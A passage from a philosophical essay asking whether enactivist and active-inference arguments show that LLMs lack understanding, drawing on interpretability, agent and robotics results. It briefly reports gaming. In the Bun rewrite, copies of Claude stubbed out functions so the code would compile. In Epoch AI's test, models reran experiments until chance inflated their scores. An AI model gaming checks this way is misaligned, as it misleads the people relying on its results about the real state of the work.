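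Preferences raise another difficulty, because the charge that designers specify an LLM's goals in advance also applies to artificial active inference agents. The researcher in the example chose 0.9 for food and 0.1 for an empty tunnel. If she swapped the two numbers, the same equations would send the mouse away from the food, which would starve a real mouse but not harm a simulated one. The agents that Albarracin and colleagues describe also have a list of preferred outcomes, and a designer has to fill it in or decide how the system will learn it.

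*The Problem of Meaning* proposes that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could itself serve as an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent, so that its surroundings would mean something to it and not just to its users. The paper also considers the objection that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Genuine autonomy might require a material body. Hipólito could accept that objection, but then her argument would depend on the body, which the equations would only describe.

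The contrast between the mouse and the LLM also depends on looking only at pretraining. In later training, developers often reward a model for completing tasks, so its actions are scored by their results. A deployed model with access to tools can open a file that contains the missing cue and remove the same 0.69 nats of uncertainty as the mouse. It probably doesn't calculate expected free energy when it does this, but on Hipólito's instrumentalist reading, neither does the mouse. She can still say that the mouse needs the food and the model doesn't, but that repeats the argument from having a stake, which active inference hasn't strengthened.

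### Is active inference enactivist?

Enactivists disagree about whether to use this mathematics. *A tale of two densities* defends the claim in its subtitle, "active inference is enactive inference". It argues that critics have confused active inference with theories that place cognition in a brain making predictions. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (2018) likewise separates the free-energy principle from the picture of the brain as a scientist testing hypotheses.

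In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer reply that many claims of compatibility misread enactivism. In particular, they object that people who make these claims tend to ignore the difference between a system's structure and its organisation. A living cell constantly replaces its molecules, so its structure changes, but it remains a cell as long as its processes keep producing one another. For an enactivist, that organisation is what makes it a living thing. A statistical boundary doesn't capture that organisation, since a pendulum clock can have such a boundary without producing any of its own parts.

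Korbak (2019), in *Computational enactivism under the free energy principle*, argues that the free energy principle can reconcile enactivism with computationalism, the view that minds compute. That would be awkward for Hipólito, who opposes computationalism, because her opponents could then use the same mathematics to defend it.

*The Problem of Meaning* argues that it is too early to call the free-energy principle and enactivism incompatible. Some critics say that a system that minimises free energy would lack "interactional asymmetry", which requires the agent itself, and not just its environment, to regulate how the two interact. The paper responds that each framework needs the other: enactivism explains how anything can mean something to an agent, and the free-energy principle provides a formal model of the properties that enactivists attribute to agents. If this is right, Hipólito's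 claim that words mean nothing to an LLM has to come from enactivism rather than from the mathematics.

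## Evidence from AI systems and the replies of other enactivists

Formosa and colleagues claim that LLMs are static, do not adapt to new contexts, only react to prompts, and pursue only goals that developers set in advance. Experiments and observations can count for or against these factual claims. Formosa and colleagues also claim that only a living or embodied agent can understand language, which is a claim about what understanding is. No test result alone could refute it, because anyone who accepts it can describe a perfect score as competence without understanding.

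Some enactivists have conceded part of the factual case without changing their verdict. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) describe LLMs as adaptable, because they adjust to the conversation, the user's history and the results of their own web searches, but non-autonomous, because they have no point of view or norms of their own. Hipólito could take the same position, but she would have to give up part of the argument she published with Formosa and Montefiore.

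### Altering what a model represents

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They did not give it the rules or a description of the board, yet it almost always continued a game with a legal move. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. For a model trained on randomly generated games, the best probes got only 1.7% of squares wrong.

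A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the team also altered the model's internal activity to flip the colour of a disc, then checked whether its predictions fit the altered board. The model averaged 2.68 errors about which moves that board allowed without the alteration, and 0.12 with it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did a similar experiment on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered Austin. The prompt didn't mention Texas, but the researchers found internal features that represented it. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. When they activated features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered Constantinople. Their methods gave a satisfying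 explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The Dallas experiment weakens the claim that LLMs only react, at least if reacting means going straight from the wording of a prompt to a familiar continuation. A functionalist can also count it as evidence of understanding, because the internal state carries information about Texas, later processing uses that information, and changing the state changes the answer much as a change of belief would. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that computational functionalists can readily call LLMs agents, and that on this view a lack of direct contact with the world is no fundamental obstacle. Someone who reads a forecast of rain hasn't seen any rain, but can still infer that an umbrella would be useful.

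A radical enactivist need not agree. The experiments do show more than the covariation found in tree rings. But the metal strip in an old thermostat also does more than bend with the temperature, since it switches the heating on and off. Bending it by hand can make the heating come on in a warm room, and few people would say that the strip then falsely believes the room is cold. A radical enactivist can treat Othello-GPT's internal board the same way, as reliable and useful but without content.

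The thermostat is a poor comparison for an LLM's abilities because the Texas features can contribute to answers on many subjects, which makes them much more flexible than a metal strip. But this flexibility doesn't settle where truth and falsity come from, and a radical enactivist would still trace them to the people who use words like "capital" and "Texas". Millière (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argues that the success of these models challenges several long-held assumptions about neural networks. That success doesn't refute Hutto and Myin's view, which made no prediction about what networks could learn to do.

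### Adapting with fixed parameters

*Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) includes a comparison directly relevant to whether LLMs learn from experience. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a series of puzzle tests that people do well on without special expertise. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and eventually removed older actions from the text the model could read. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

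The testers changed what the model could carry forward from one action to the next, but not its parameters. The result therefore counts against the claim that LLMs cannot learn from real-time experience, unless learning means a lasting change inside the network. Because the testers kept the reasoning and condensed the record at the same time, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

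Barandiaran and Almendros compare an LLM to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The ARC result fits this comparison well, since the same model did almost three times as well with better notes. An enactivist might conclude that the adaptation belongs to the model and its software together. But people use notebooks too, as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, and nobody concludes from this that the person hasn't learned anything.

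Perrier and Bennett (2025) give the factual premises some support in *Position*. They argue that agents built from LLMs are not "normal agents" able to keep coherent goals and adapt across contexts, because they inherit the models' hallucinations and unpredictability even when engineers add memory and tools. They made this argument in February 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks.

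Parameters also change between versions of a model, and LLMs have begun to help make those changes. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously retrained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly loose prompt. This makes "static" a less accurate description of the technology as a whole, though Sol changed Luna's parameters and not its own.

### A robot with a low battery

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), doubts that understanding requires senses or a body. He adds that some models already combine language with images and the control of robots, so the enactivist objection that LLMs lack a body would not apply to them anyway.

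Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, is more cautious in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He discusses SayCan, a robot system in which a language model proposes actions without accounting for what the robot's surroundings allow at that moment. The model did not learn language by talking to people while doing things with them, and Shanahan thinks the robot's small repertoire of instructions and descriptions hardly compares with what people do together through language.

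A later experiment, *Butter-Bench* (2025), comes closer to the enactivist's concerns. The company Andon Labs put LLMs in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them household errands such as delivering butter. The robot had to find the right package, for example, and wait for the recipient to confirm the pick-up. The best models scored 40%, against an average of 95% for people, and they had most trouble with planning routes and social understanding. These scores support the claim that LLMs adapt poorly to new physical contexts, though the models date from 2025.

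During one run the battery was low and the robot failed to dock with its charger. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model in control, wrote pages of melodramatic text about an existential crisis. The model had been trained on a great many stories about failing robots, which would explain the text without any fear, though an onlooker might take it for the fear of a creature whose life depends on finding power. If the battery had run out, someone could have charged it and started the same model again with nothing lost, which isn't possible with a starved bacterium.

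So for Hipólito, the vacuum cleaner would have a body only in the weak sense. A functionalist would be more interested in the 40%, because a system that often fails to notice what the people around it need lacks some of the capacities that functionalists think make up understanding.

### A long project and a failed invention

The strongest evidence against the claim that LLMs only react comes from long projects in which they respond to the results of their own work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into another programming language, Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. After 11 days the new version passed the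 entire existing test suite. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

None of the first draft worked. At one stage about 16,000 errors kept the program from compiling, and the copies of Claude divided these among themselves. Two days after the first full run of the tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner later counted 19 known faults that the translation had introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Only a system that could adjust to new information could have done this. As in the ARC comparison, the adjustments accumulated in code and written instructions outside the network.

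The project does not refute the premise about goals. Sumner chose the task, decided what would count as success and spent most of the 11 days checking the output and correcting the process. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, the copies of Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which met the request but defeated its purpose. He added a rule for the reviewers, and within hours the copies stopped doing this.

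Formosa and colleagues could accept most of this. They allow that AI systems can "process feedback and adjust behaviours", but distinguish this from revising fundamental values. They also credit some machines with basic autonomy, the ability to follow a complex algorithm without human input in real time. But if long, self-correcting work counts only as basic machine autonomy, their case against LLMs rests almost entirely on where the goals come from, and much less on rigidity.

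Results at open-ended invention are more favourable to them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared their work with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

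Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for its method's slower training. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results.

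This only partly supports the claim that LLMs cannot get beyond their training. Newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training also failed to match it fully, so part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea, not just in coming up with it. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have, which suggests that the limit isn't fixed. The test is even weaker evidence about whether LLMs understand language, since most people who understand English well couldn't have invented the method either.

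### Does fluent language require sense-making?

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Hipólito's argument about LLMs. But enactivists have been debating similar arguments among themselves, largely because LLMs can do things that many of them had thought impossible without a living body.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents this as a dilemma. Either LLMs make sense of things without a biological body, or fluent, sensible language doesn't require sense-making. The paper argues for the first option and proposes that LLMs are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. If the second option were true, it argues, enactivists would find it harder to maintain that human cognition is bound up with lived experience, because so much competence would be possible without sense-making.

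Hipólito's texts point to the second option. Formosa and colleagues describe the apparent agency of AI systems as "an illusion or mimicking of agency", which implies that a system can produce the right outputs without being an agent. They allow that artificial agents could exist in the future, so Hipólito could accept that a machine might one day make sense of things, but she couldn't accept that present LLMs do without giving up the 2025 paper's main claim about them.

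Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, offer a way to accept this consequence. They asked GPT-3, an early LLM, a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic. Its answer described feeling anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus, and could easily have come from a participant. They explain this by noting that speakers constantly rearrange familiar patterns of language, which carry traces of the experience and understanding that produced them. An LLM can therefore produce text that makes sense to readers by recombining those patterns. On this account, the model's competence depends on sense-making, but the people who wrote and read the text do all of it.

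Hipólito could adopt this explanation almost unchanged, since it also says that meaning arises from a community's use of language. She would have to disagree with some of her allies, though. Durt and colleagues think LLMs have made some classic sceptical arguments obsolete, and they say Searle's Chinese Room needs revision. Barandiaran and Almendros also warn against relying on it. They calculate that a person doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand would need about 500 million years of full-time work to summarise one essay, and they doubt that intuitions about a man with a rulebook hold at that scale.

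However, the appeal to patterns explains only what LLMs learn from, and a functionalist will ask what they learn. The move lists given to Othello-GPT were patterns too, and the network used them to build something that worked like a board. The explanation also covers less of what current models do. As Barandiaran and Almendros describe, developers now let models generate their own chains of reasoning and reward the better ones, and they train smaller models on hundreds of thousands of these machine-written examples. Human language is still the starting point, but a growing share of the patterns doesn't come from human sense-making.

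In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes context, the wider setting in which people use language, from *co-text*, the surrounding words. He thinks LLMs work only with co-text, but that co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well. Given this distinction, the 2025 paper's claim that LLMs don't adapt to new contexts is wrong about co-text but could still be right about context.

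Hipólito's position is probably closest to that of Birhane and McGann (2024). *Large Models of What?* argues that enthusiasts wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. For Birhane and McGann, language is something people do, and it requires embodiment, participation and precariousness, none of which LLMs have. Their example is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary invented by people who need to get a message past automated moderation and have something to lose if the filter catches it.

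In his commentary *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, calls the article "really wrong, but wrong in some interesting ways". He notes that the article treats the three features as non-computational. That seems easiest to defend for precariousness, which no amount of conversation could give a model. Participation is easier to observe. Cuffari and colleagues cite a study of early ChatGPT logs in which users announced that instructions or files were on the way, and the model gave a long answer before they had finished. That is poor participation, but further training might correct it.

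Barandiaran and Almendros agree that LLMs are not autonomous agents, but they also argue that an LLM, which they call a "library-that-talks", changes what its users can do. Someone who drafts an email with an LLM may no longer be able to separate her own intention from the wording it supplied. They call this *midtended* agency. Hipólito could accept all of this, since her commentary on Schneider was also about what people do with AI and who is responsible for it.

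Cuffari and colleagues argue that in ordinary conversation, two autonomous people shape a meaning that neither owns. With a chatbot, only the user takes up the meaning and carries it forward, which they call *susceptive sense-making*. This idea fits well with the second option in the dilemma because it explains how a conversation can be meaningful when only one side makes sense of it.

The account is harder to apply when no person takes part in the conversation. In the Bun project, one copy of Claude reviewed code written by another and explained that the code would free the same memory twice, although it compiled and looked plausible. The project adopted the correction. An enactivist can say that the exchange had meaning only because Sumner wanted a working program and people would use it. A functionalist will reply that the explanation was correct and led to the fix whether or not any person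 read it.
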